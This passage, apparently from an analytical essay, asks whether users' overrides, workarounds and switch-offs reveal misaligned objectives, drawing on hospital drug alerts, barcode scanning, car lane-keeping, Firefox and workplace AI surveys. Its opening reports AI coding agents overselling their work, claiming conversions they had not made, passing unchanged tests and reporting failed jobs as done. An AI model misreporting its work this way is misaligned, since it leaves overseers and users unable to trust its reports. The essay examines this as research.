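Of these faults, misreported work most strongly suggests misalignment, because a plausible training proxy would produce it. If graders reward work that looks finished, training can teach an agent to make unfinished work look finished. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) describes such behaviour from the experience of an expert user, Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety group's chief scientist.

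Greenblatt reports that agents often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. In one case, an agent was supposed to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and described this as an "additive approach". The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't. Another agent ran a script to set up new machines, received error messages and reported only that the job was done.

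These cases are better evidence of a wrong objective than an ordinary bug. The agents could give the right answer when asked directly, so they didn't lack the information. The errors also made the work look more successful than it was. An agent that was merely bad at judging its work should sometimes report failure when it has succeeded, but Greenblatt almost never saw an agent express doubt about the quality of its work. Experts could test this by reviewing randomly chosen tasks and counting the false reports of success and of failure. Counting only the reports that programmers objected to would bias the result, since they have more reason to complain when an agent falsely claims success than when it underrates its work.

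Greenblatt, who had no access to the training, speculates that training on tasks that are hard to grade produced a general tendency toward "apparent-success-seeking". He also writes that many of the examples could be partly failures of capability. The essay draws mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are no longer Anthropic's newest models, and on unusually difficult work that agents did for long periods without supervision. Greenblatt expected the problem to be much rarer in ordinary programming, and gave a 70 per cent chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year, at least on comparable tasks.

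Serious cases seem uncommon in ordinary sessions. Baumann and colleagues report that later work with their data found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of sessions. Pushback is so much more frequent that its overall rate would barely change if the rate of severe overselling doubled. These cases are even harder to detect because a programmer may notice the problem only after committing the code. Greenblatt describes feeling that a project was going well and discovering later that the agent had done much less than it seemed.

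## Hospitals: overrides and workarounds judged by experts

Qualified experts had not checked most of the work that users rejected in the chat and coding logs. Hospital researchers have done this kind of check for more than twenty years. When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software compares it with the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination of drugs or a dose too high for weak kidneys. The doctor can follow the warning or override it, often after picking a reason from a list. Pharmacists and doctors who weren't involved can later read the patient's chart and judge whether the doctor's choice was right.

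Most of these systems apply rules that people wrote, such as a list of drugs that shouldn't be taken together, so they didn't acquire a proxy objective through training. The hospital studies can show how well rejection by clinically trained users indicates faults in a system, but not how training produces a wrong objective.

### Similar rates, opposite verdicts

Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020). Clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of alerts on average, and expert reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate. Much of that spread comes from mixing different kinds of alert. One of the 23 studies, by Nanji and colleagues in 2014, covered several kinds in the same outpatient practices. The last column here combines the other two to estimate how many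 of every 100 alerts doctors overrode wrongly.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, per 100 alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85.0% | 57% | 37 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Weak kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |

Doctors overrode kidney and allergy alerts at almost the same rate. The reviewers agreed with the doctors' overrides of allergy alerts but not with their overrides of kidney alerts. A hospital that switched off the alerts doctors overrode most often would lose the kidney warnings before the allergy warnings, even though doctors most needed to follow the kidney warnings.

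The type of alert doesn't determine whether an override is appropriate either. In one intensive care unit in the review, clinicians overrode 97.1 per cent of kidney alerts, and reviewers judged 87.5 per cent of those overrides appropriate. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, examined kidney alerts from the same three years as Nanji's study and found almost the same override rate, 78.2 per cent. They judged 29.4 per cent of the overrides appropriate, compared with Nanji's 12 per cent. Both teams thought the doctors were usually wrong to override, but the exact percentage evidently depends on the sample and the criteria.

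Some evidence suggests that the reviewers' verdicts are related to patient harm. An intensive care study that Poly and colleagues summarise found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This comparison is weakened by the inclusion of potential injuries, which could have happened but didn't.

Poly and colleagues cite a study in which only about one allergy alert in ten was a definite match between the prescribed drug and a potentially life-threatening allergy. Many of the others went off because the drug belonged to a related group. If the designers counted missed dangers but not needless interruptions, they gave the software the wrong target. If the software had no record that the patient had taken the drug safely before, that was a capability failure. Poly and colleagues recommend raising the threshold for alerts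 to address the first problem and recording which drugs a patient has tolerated to address the second. The expert reviews show that the doctors were right to override the alerts, but they don't show which problem was responsible.

### Reviewing 496 overrides

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) shows most clearly what reviewers mean by "appropriate". It examined warnings about drug interactions in 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices' software blocked the most dangerous combinations outright. Clinicians could override warnings about the next level down, combinations likely to cause serious injury, but had to give a reason. They overrode 14,966 of these warnings in three years, about 60 per cent of the total.

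Among clinicians who had received at least 20 alerts, the researchers took the 62 with the highest override rates and picked eight overrides at random from each. A physician and a pharmacist then screened the drug pairs in these 496 overrides. They classed an override as inappropriate if the pair carried certain serious risks, such as the sharp drop in blood pressure that sildenafil (Viagra) causes when taken with nitroglycerin. They classed the other 338 overrides (68.2 per cent) as appropriate.

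A pharmacist read the patients' records for all 338 defensible overrides to see whether the clinicians had done what they said they would. A physician independently reviewed 80 of them, and the two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84. Clinicians kept only 43 of their 121 promises to monitor the patient. Overall, they followed through in 214 cases. So although 68.2 per cent of the original 496 overrides were defensible, only 43 per cent were both defensible and properly followed up.

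The promises also show that an alert can be useful even when overriding it is appropriate. A doctor who reads the warning, prescribes both drugs and orders a blood test has used the information, although the log records a rejection. In 35 of the appropriate overrides, the clinician promised to adjust the dose as recommended, and in 21 of those the clinician did so. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports 742 overrides of a blood pressure alert, most of which were postponements. In 650 of them, doctors said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

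Two features of the Harvard study limit what we can conclude from its figure of 68.2 per cent. The sample came from the heaviest overriders, who may be more careless than their colleagues. Work by Cho and colleagues on kidney alerts suggests that this matters little, where they judged 28.4 per cent of overrides appropriate among the heaviest overriders and 31.6 per cent among the others they sampled. The Harvard reviewers also consulted some of the drug databases that had supplied the alert rules. If a database exaggerated a risk, the software would have given a needless warning and the reviewers might have upheld it.

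### How useless warnings spoil useful ones

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people who receive many useless warnings to dismiss the useful ones too. A small calculation shows how this can happen even to a sensible person. Suppose that catching a useful warning is worth *b* to a doctor, reading any warning costs her *c*, and a fraction *p* of warnings are useful. Reading them is worthwhile only if

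*p* × *b* > *c*.

Suppose *b* is 20 and *c* is 1, so reading the warnings is worth her time only if at least 5 in every 100 are useful. If 8 in 100 are useful, she reads every warning. The hospital then adds 100 useless warnings that look the same. Now only 8 in 200 are useful, so she dismisses them all, including the 8 she used to act on, which are as good as before. Her overrides are evidence about the whole stream of warnings, and an investigator can't use a single override as evidence against the warning she overrode.

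In practice the change is probably less calculated. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes alert fatigue as a shift from deliberate to habitual judgement. It cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and felt less vigilant than nurses who received fewer than 10. The review notes that this study relied partly on self-reports and can't establish cause.

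In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul where conditions could cause alert fatigue. The alerts were about 20 drugs whose warnings doctors often ignored. They judged each alert and the doctor's response separately, which most studies don't do.

| | Doctor responded appropriately | Doctor responded inappropriately | Could not be decided |
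| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The doctors responded appropriately 92.4 per cent of the time, mostly by ignoring irrelevant alerts, but they dismissed 15 of the 28 relevant ones. A doctor who ignored every alert would have scored nearly as well while missing all 28. Park and colleagues blame habit for the missed alerts, which is plausible, though they had no comparison group of doctors who received fewer alerts. They attribute the irrelevant alerts to rules that didn't account for the individual patient's condition, which sounds more like missing information than a wrong aim.

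The three reviewers in Seoul agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.47 for the alerts and 0.28 for the responses. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category, as they did here, so these figures may understate the reviewers' agreement. Still, with only 28 relevant alerts, a few changed verdicts would alter the result.

Fatigue doesn't fully explain the overrides, because clinicians in the Harvard practices still overrode warnings about dangerous drug combinations after the practices had removed many false alarms. Cho and colleagues report 197,288 alerts of all kinds among the 1,718 prescribers in those practices over three years, an average of less than one per prescriber per week. Some prescribers received far more, but habit may matter as much as volume. About 36 per cent of kidney alert overrides were appropriate when the doctor was renewing a prescription, compared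 with only about 5 per cent when the drug was new. The most common reason given was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and reviewers accepted it in about a third of cases.

Some alerts are useful in principle but reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to check a newly admitted patient's home medicines. The reminder also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record. That doctor would rightly dismiss it, and the dismissal would reveal a fault in the trigger rather than in the reminder's purpose.

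Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting them for a while, but this can also silence alerts that matter. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients who later developed sepsis often set off false alarms early on. When the researchers simulated muting after an alarm, these early alarms silenced the later ones that mattered, and the model's accuracy score fell to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found that an eight-hour silence would leave staff with far fewer alerts to override, but that most of the remaining alerts would still be false, in about the same proportion as before.

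### Workarounds at the bedside

Overrides are an option the software offers, but nurses who use barcode systems have also found ways to avoid its checks altogether. The nurse is meant to scan the patient's wristband and the medicine so that the computer can check that they match the prescription. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals by watching nurses, interviewing staff, attending meetings and analysing logs. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes.

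Nurses taped copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes and carts, or wore them on their sleeves, so they could scan without going to the bed. Some carts were too large for the patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and couldn't see the on-screen warning when they had the wrong patient. Some barcodes wouldn't scan because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan them.

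In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses recorded 10.3 per cent of medicines without a confirming scan. In 77 per cent of these cases the only reason logged was that the scan had failed, and in another 16 per cent the barcode was missing or unreadable. When nurses couldn't confirm the patient's identity, the usual reasons were a bad wristband (60 per cent) or faulty equipment such as a dead battery (22 per cent). These are the nurses' own explanations, and Koppel and colleagues warn against using them to measure how common each cause is. The explanations still suggest that nurses mostly shared the system's aim but struggled with its hardware and supplies.

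A workaround can be dangerous even when it reveals a real design fault, as when the oversized cart was left in the corridor. Sometimes the design is sound and the workaround is still safe, such as when a nurse gives an urgent drug first and scans it afterwards. Koppel and colleagues say that workarounds may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, but they didn't measure harm. The same barcode systems prompted nurses to change the drug or the patient nearly 24,000 times in a year, so bypassing them risked missing errors.

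In *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, a Dutch team (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) observed nurses in four hospitals giving 5,793 doses to 1,230 patients and measured errors. Nurses used workarounds for about two-thirds of the doses, and the odds of an error were 3.06 times as high for those doses as for the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). If 5 per cent of doses without a workaround had errors, for example, that ratio would imply errors in about 14 per cent of doses with one.

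Under the study's protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), pharmacy students accompanied the nurses, who thought the students were there to monitor the distribution of medicines. After each round, the students compared their notes with the prescriptions and the ward's rules.

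The protocol also gives two reasons for caution. It defines a workaround as a departure from the ward's procedures and counts departures from hospital policy as errors, so the two could overlap. The rules also differed between hospitals. In one, nurses were supposed to leave a sleeping patient's medicine at the bedside and register it as given, but Koppel and colleagues list as a workaround recording a medicine before the patient has taken it.

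Workload may explain some of the association too. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, found that the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when each nurse had six or more patients as when each had five or fewer, and 3.6 times as high on the late evening round as in the morning. A nurse's experience made no significant difference. An overworked nurse may skip the scan and also forget a dose, without the skipped scan causing the missed dose. The protocol's planned adjustments covered the time of day and the number of drugs per patient, but not the number of patients per nurse.

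The Dutch results are a good reason to distrust workarounds as a guide to safe practice, but they don't show how many errors better scanning would prevent. They also don't show that the barcode system was badly designed, because a nurse with too many patients may skip steps even in a well-designed one.

Workarounds can also keep a fault from being repaired. Blijleven and colleagues point out that designers may never hear of a problem if users quietly get round it. In the Dutch hospital they studied, a doctor who wanted to prescribe 3.75 mg of prednisone could choose only 2.5 or 5 mg in the system. Designers can see exactly which option is missing when users work around a gap like this, but only if someone observes the workaround.

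### Clinicians who reject machine-learning advice

More recent studies cover systems that learn from data, including one built on a general language model. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. An assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, read the notes clinicians typed during consultations and showed advice with a green, yellow or red signal, where red meant a critical concern.

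A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in about 92 per cent of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases (about 4 per cent). Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. At most 42 of the 232 refusals can therefore have been responses to advice the panel rated unsafe or inappropriate.

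The panel judged 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions unjustified. Only 232 of the 1,000 were refusals, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions the clinician had followed some or all of the advice. Many had probably followed one recommendation but not another that the panel thought important. A log that counted partial use as acceptance would miss most of the decisions the panel criticised.

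The expert ratings don't prove that the advice helped patients. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0 per cent of the others, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Incomplete adherence may have hidden a benefit, and the trial was too small to detect a modest one. It is also possible that advice the experts considered sound made little difference to patients.

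*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) scored clinicians against known diagnoses. Clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases. When they accepted its suggestion, their final diagnosis was right 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.7 per cent when they rejected it. Specialist professors rejected the AI's suggestions more often than junior staff did, but were right in only 11 of 26 rejections. The clinicians worked from images without the patient present, so they had little chance to use the outside knowledge that often justifies an override on the ward.

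Other studies treat acceptance as a sign of success. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that MedGuard, a machine-learning system, raised alerts on only 2.28 per cent of prescriptions and that doctors accepted 56.55 per cent of them. Most rule-based systems do worse. But doctors could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which may improve the paperwork without changing treatment. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (2025) reports that overrides fell from 87.64 to 33.29 per cent after researchers added confidence scores to an AI's diagnoses, and presents this as better alignment between the AI and clinicians. But overrides could also have fallen partly because some clinicians stopped catching the AI's mistakes. To tell the difference, reviewers would have to check the advice that clinicians used to reject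 and now accept.

### What carries over to general assistants

The hospital percentages don't apply to chatbots, because a drug alert interrupts someone who didn't ask for it, while a chatbot usually answers a request. Reviewers can also look up a drug interaction, but no panel can say whether the office worker's letter to her supplier should have been warmer. Expert review is therefore much better suited to an assistant's factual and technical work than to matters of taste.

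For that kind of work, developers could copy the Seoul design and judge the answer and the user's response separately. They would also need to follow what users did next. An earlier study of the Seoul system counted only log entries and found that doctors overrode 61.9 per cent of alerts. Park and colleagues read the charts and found that many doctors had cancelled an order after an alert, then re-entered it within 48 hours. Of their 382 cases, 182 were logged as accepted alerts, but at least 155 of those were overrides. A chatbot's log would similarly show an acceptance when a user accepts a draft and then rewrites it elsewhere.

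Developers should be especially careful about letting a system learn directly from overrides. The proposed remedies in the 2026 review of alert fatigue include software that learns each prescriber's responses and suppresses alerts accordingly. If such software learned only from the responses of the doctors in Nanji's study, it would hide the kidney warnings along with the needless allergy ones.

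## Surveys and field data on disabled features and quiet non-compliance

Hospital reviewers could check each override against a patient's chart. Researchers have no such record for people who switch an assistant off, never open it or pretend to use it, so they have to inspect settings, ask questions or run experiments.

### An off switch that few people used

After users protested against plans to put more AI into the Firefox browser, Mozilla rushed to release controls for turning the features off. Enzor-DeMeo reports in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* (2026) that about 1 per cent of users turned off all the AI features and 3 per cent turned off particular ones. People were more likely to turn off features that felt like generative AI than features like translation.

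The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* concludes that people wanted the option but didn't want to use it. But the protesters may not be typical users. Firefox has around 200 million monthly users, so 1 per cent would be 2 million people, enough for a loud protest.

Enzor-DeMeo, Mozilla's chief executive, warns against reading the figures as approval of AI. People who never open the chatbot in the sidebar have no reason to switch it off. Others may not know that the controls exist, and the strongest objectors may have changed browser before the controls arrived. If 5 per cent of users had tried the chatbot, and 1 per cent of all users had tried it and then switched it off, the switch-off rate among those who tried it would be 20 per cent. Mozilla would have to publish this rate for each feature before outsiders could judge how well any of them serve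 people.

The main switch also covers very different features. Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* lists translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, tab groups, link previews and the chatbot. Someone could turn them all off because they dislike one. Guides like this suggest that some people want to disable AI features, but they don't show how many.

### Drivers who switch off lane keeping

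Cars provide better evidence, because researchers can inspect the settings and know a good deal about what annoys drivers. When a car drifts out of its lane, a lane-keeping aid warns the driver or steers the car back. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, checked 983 cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Its *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that only 51 per cent had the lane-keeping aid on, while at least 90 per cent had other crash-avoidance systems on. Drivers kept 54 per cent of vibrating warnings on, compared with 46 per cent of audible ones. The lane-keeping aid was on in 86 per cent of Volvo XC90s, where turning it off took several steps through a menu.

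A later study of more than 2,000 cars found lane systems switched on in 87 per cent. *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025) gives a range from 56 to 99 per cent depending on the manufacturer. According to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), four of the six manufacturers now mainly used vibration or let drivers choose it. But in just over half of the cars, drivers had to turn the system off through a menu instead of with a button. Cox described the new designs as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". The fall in switch-offs from 49 to 13 per cent therefore reflects both better systems and the greater difficulty of turning them off, and the studies can't show how much each contributed.

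Drivers can also dislike how a system works without rejecting its aim. Cox and colleagues found that 71 per cent of cars with a visual speed warning had it on, but only 14 per cent of cars with an audible warning had the sound on, though both serve the same purpose. The audible warning may do more good, since audible alerts reduce speeding and drivers can easily miss a visual one.

European surveys report more switching off. Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed about 1,560 car owners in January 2025 and found that 54 per cent turned off at least one of five driver aids at least some of the time. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 500 truck drivers.

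| Source | What it measured | Lane aid off | Emergency braking off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cox and colleagues | Setting found in American cars | 13% | 7% |
| Which? | British owners who turn it off at least sometimes | 42% | 34% |
| ETSC | German truck drivers who turn it off | 56% | 5% |

These figures measure different things. Most new cars in Britain switch the aids back on at every start, so the British figure includes owners who turned one off for a single awkward journey. The American cars kept their last setting, and the researchers saw only the setting on the day they checked.

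Drivers' reasons differ by feature too. Most of the British drivers who turned off speed assistance felt they didn't need it, while half of those who turned off lane keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Among the German truck drivers, 53 per cent found the warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, but 32 per cent had received no instruction in using the systems.

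People can also avoid the aid that protects them best. *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025) cites an international study in which lane keeping reduced crash rates the most, by 19.1 per cent. Some studies linked adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, to an 8 per cent increase in crash rates, possibly because drivers rely on it too much. The FIA European Bureau's *Expert study on ADAS and DCAS* (2026) surveyed over 13,500 members of European motoring clubs and found that 69 per cent used adaptive cruise control often or always. Nearly a third didn't use lane keeping, and another third turned it off.

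Even so, some drivers may be right to turn off lane keeping. Haghani and colleagues note that some cars steer abruptly and are hard to override, and an average reduction in crashes is weak evidence about those cars. One owner told Which? that her car corrected her steering when she crossed the centre line to get past parked cars.

### When the rating is the target

Part of the problem with lane keeping is that manufacturers were pursuing something close to the wrong objective. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, takes points away from cars that lack a lane-keeping aid or don't have it on by default. In *Is technology ruining new cars?*, Passingham quotes the head of Euro NCAP complaining that manufacturers "went for it just to get the points". An engineer at Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, told Passingham that making a car as insurable as possible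 often conflicts with minimizing false interventions. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to raise the score, and a car could keep its points even if its lane keeping annoyed the driver.

Other complaints are about errors, such as some cars reading an unofficial 5 mph sign as 50 or a three-tonne weight limit as 30. Passingham also writes that expensive cars with more sensors and more training on real roads, such as the top versions of the BMW i5, can satisfy the raters without annoying the driver. This suggests a capability failure in the cheaper cars. Both explanations could be true, because a score that leaves out false interventions gives manufacturers little reason to pay for better sensors.

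Euro NCAP (2025) has since changed the score, partly because of consumers' complaints. From 2026, the score includes how smoothly lane keeping works in everyday driving, and testers check speed-limit information on real roads. If drivers switch off lane keeping less often in cars tuned for the new score, and those cars have the same sensors and kind of off switch as before, the old score was probably part of the reason drivers switched it off.

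### Feedback buttons on YouTube

Some controls let users ask a system to behave differently without turning it off. *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 Mozilla Foundation study, tested YouTube's controls of this kind. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Each group's button sent YouTube a different type of feedback, except in a comparison group, where it sent none. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

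Compared with giving no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29 per cent, "Dislike" 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent. YouTube objected that it doesn't intend these controls to block whole topics. That is fair, since someone who rejects one video about a war may still want news of it. But it also means that users can press a button expecting it to do something its designers didn't intend.

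A later audit found one of the buttons much more effective. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) had automated accounts watch many videos on a topic and then use one control repeatedly. "Not interested" removed an average of 88 per cent of the topic's videos from the home page, although the controls had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. Real people may press the button only once or twice and go on watching related videos. In the same researchers' survey of 300 American adults, 44 per cent didn't know the button existed.

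YouTube may have changed its system since the two studies were done, but they still suggest why people stop giving feedback. Someone who rejects a video and sees a similar one the next day may stop complaining, even though she is no happier with the recommendations.

### Employees who avoid or fake AI use

An employee who dislikes an assistant at work may not be free to turn it off. Companies that sell AI or related software have paid for several prominent surveys of what employees do instead. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, an SAP subsidiary that sells tools for getting staff to use new software. In the past 30 days, 54 per cent of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work manually, and another 33 per cent hadn't used AI at all.

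Lichtenberg's article adds these groups together, and its headline says 80 per cent of white-collar workers "outright refuse" to comply. Neither group fits that description. An employee who wrote one email by hand in a month would count as having bypassed AI. If the two groups don't overlap, 54 of the 67 per cent who use AI had bypassed it at least once, about what one would expect if people choose tools to suit the task. WalkMe's report describes the people who had never used AI as unreached rather than resistant, and says they had the least training and support.

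Lichtenberg also writes that workers avoid AI because they fear what will happen if it works too well. The figures in the article don't establish that motive, and they suggest a simpler possibility, that workers find their tools inadequate. Only 21 per cent of workers considered their tools adequate, while 88 per cent of executives thought employees had adequate tools.

Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, has run two surveys that produced headlines about sabotage. In the first, 31 per cent of 800 employees said they were working against their company's AI strategy. Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* (2025) gives the behaviour behind that figure:

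| Behaviour | Share of employees |
| --- | --- |
| Entered company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% |
| Used AI tools the employer didn't permit | 20% |
| Knew of an AI security leak and didn't report it | 16% |
| Tampered with performance measures, produced poor work on purpose, or refused AI tools or training | About 10% |

The two most common kinds of sabotage involve using AI tools the company didn't choose. These are workarounds, and they may well be evidence against the official tool. More than a third of employees paid for AI tools themselves because their company didn't offer the ones they preferred. Writer then asked, "What are the main reasons you're working against your company's generative AI strategy?" Someone who simply prefers a different chatbot may not think of that as working against the company's strategy.

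Writer's second survey, conducted with the research firm Workplace Intelligence from December 2025 to January 2026, found that 29 per cent of 1,200 employees admitted to sabotage. Writer counted refusing to use AI as sabotage, but the survey accepted only employees who already used generative AI at work, so it left out anyone who refused completely. Writer's press release lists Ireland and the Benelux countries among the places surveyed, while *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), also from Writer, lists Australia instead.

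*Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports that, of the employees who admitted to sabotage, 30 per cent cited fear for their jobs, 28 per cent security risks, 26 per cent the effect on their creativity or value to the company, and 26 per cent a badly executed strategy. Fear for jobs was the most common of these reasons, but only 29 per cent of the employees surveyed admitted to sabotage, so those who cited this fear were about 9 per cent of the whole sample. These figures cover workers of all ages, although the headline is about Gen Z.

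Some employees also reported pretending to use AI systems, according to Workplace Insight's *Workers sabotage AI rollout as mistrust in the tech grows, survey finds*. They may have good reason to, since 60 per cent of executives in the same survey planned to lay off employees who couldn't or wouldn't use AI. An employee who fakes use to keep her job may also be unwilling to admit it in a survey about her company, so both the usage log and the survey could understate how common faking is.

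### Attributing workplace incidents to developers

Surveys of avoidance don't show what the avoided systems were built to do. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicts between what workers want from AI and what developers prefer. They concluded that 74 per cent of the misaligned tasks in workplace incidents could be attributed to developers, who tended to put too much weight on efficiency and speed.

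The researchers started with 1,256 entries in a public database of AI incidents, mostly drawn from news reports. OpenAI's GPT-5 identified 286 incidents that had happened at work, then searched the reports for 171 occupational tasks, such as gathering legal research. Separately, 202 workers who knew these tasks well and 197 developers rated how an AI should perform them, using twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as practical versus imaginative and fast versus explainable.

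GPT-5 then judged whether the AI in each incident had shown the opposite of a trait that workers wanted, and whether the incident would still have happened without that mismatch. This produced 378 cases of a misaligned task. The researchers attributed a case to developers if the developers' ratings also differed from the workers' by more than half a point on a five-point scale, even on a single trait. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues report the share attributed to developers as 73.6 per cent, but their counts, 293 of 378, give 77.5 per cent.

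So the figure is the share of failures in which developers, as a group, favoured something workers didn't want, not the share that haste caused. Efficiency and speed are relevant because the largest disagreements were over whether answers should be basic or precise and whether decisions should be fast or explainable. The 197 developers came from an earlier survey, and nothing indicates that they had built the systems in the incidents, so their preferences are weak evidence of what those systems' designers intended.

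The researchers also call a system misaligned whenever it lacked a trait workers wanted, which includes many capability failures. In 58.8 per cent of the misaligned cases, workers wanted precision and the AI was too basic. In law, the researchers attribute invented court cases to an AI that was too imaginative, but a system may invent cases because it can't find real ones. Two researchers agreed closely with GPT-5's labels (kappa of 0.90), but their agreement doesn't show that a different trait would have prevented the incident.

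The clearest example of a wrong objective is the software Amazon used to manage its Flex delivery drivers. It decided which drivers to dismiss largely by measuring punctuality, and penalised them for traffic and bad weather. The investigators knew what the system measured and could see where that differed from good driving. But the study's survey asked human resources staff, rather than the drivers who were harmed, what they wanted from such software.

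### Which reasons a survey can separate

Price, the simplest rival explanation, can't explain much of the avoidance described here. Switching off an AI feature in Firefox doesn't save any money, and employees who pay for their own chatbot are willing to spend money on AI. Price matters more before a purchase. The car maker Dacia told Passingham that it accepts lower safety ratings partly because its customers don't want to use or pay for some of the aids.

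Surveys can also identify people who don't understand a feature. *Choosing a new vehicle*, by the British road safety charity Brake, asked 87 drivers why they had turned off emergency braking and let them choose several answers. About 36 per cent found it annoying, 33 per cent didn't think it would make them safer and 18 per cent didn't understand what it did. A manufacturer could help the last group with better instructions. But "annoying" could describe an accurate alarm at a bad moment, a false alarm from a poor sensor or an alarm designed to win points. A driver usually can't tell which of these she has, so asking her can't separate a wrong objective from a capability failure.

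Job fears, privacy and principle are harder to tell apart, because people can hold several objections at once. An employee who chooses the security answer in Writer's survey may be worried about her own data or the company's. Someone who objects to AI's effect on creativity may be objecting on principle or complaining about bland drafts. Behaviour can help identify people who object on principle, since they should often switch a feature off before trying it, and better drafts shouldn't bring them back. Mozilla could look for the first pattern in Firefox by comparing when people first used a feature with when they disabled it.

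Resentment of a forced rollout is also difficult to measure by asking employees. An employee who says the strategy is bad may dislike being told what to do, or may have been given a bad tool. A company could test for resentment by giving the same assistant to two randomly chosen groups and requiring only one to use it. If faking and workarounds are much more common in the group required to use it, the mandate explains part of the avoidance.

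The last rival explanation is that people give up on software too quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on forecasts by a statistical model or a person. Participants who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

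Later work suggests that the effect depends on whether people have seen errors. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) found no difference in how much people relied on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers. A difference appeared after people saw the advisers err, but showing that an adviser could learn offset this effect.

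Something similar may happen on the road. Both Which? and Haghani and colleagues report that a single bad experience can lead a driver to turn an aid off. A survey can record that experience, but it can't show whether the driver overreacted to a rare mistake by a good system or correctly recognised a mistake that the system makes every week. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how often the system is wrong, as Dietvorst and colleagues did. Without that information, even a sharp rise in switch-offs after an error is weak evidence about the system's objective.

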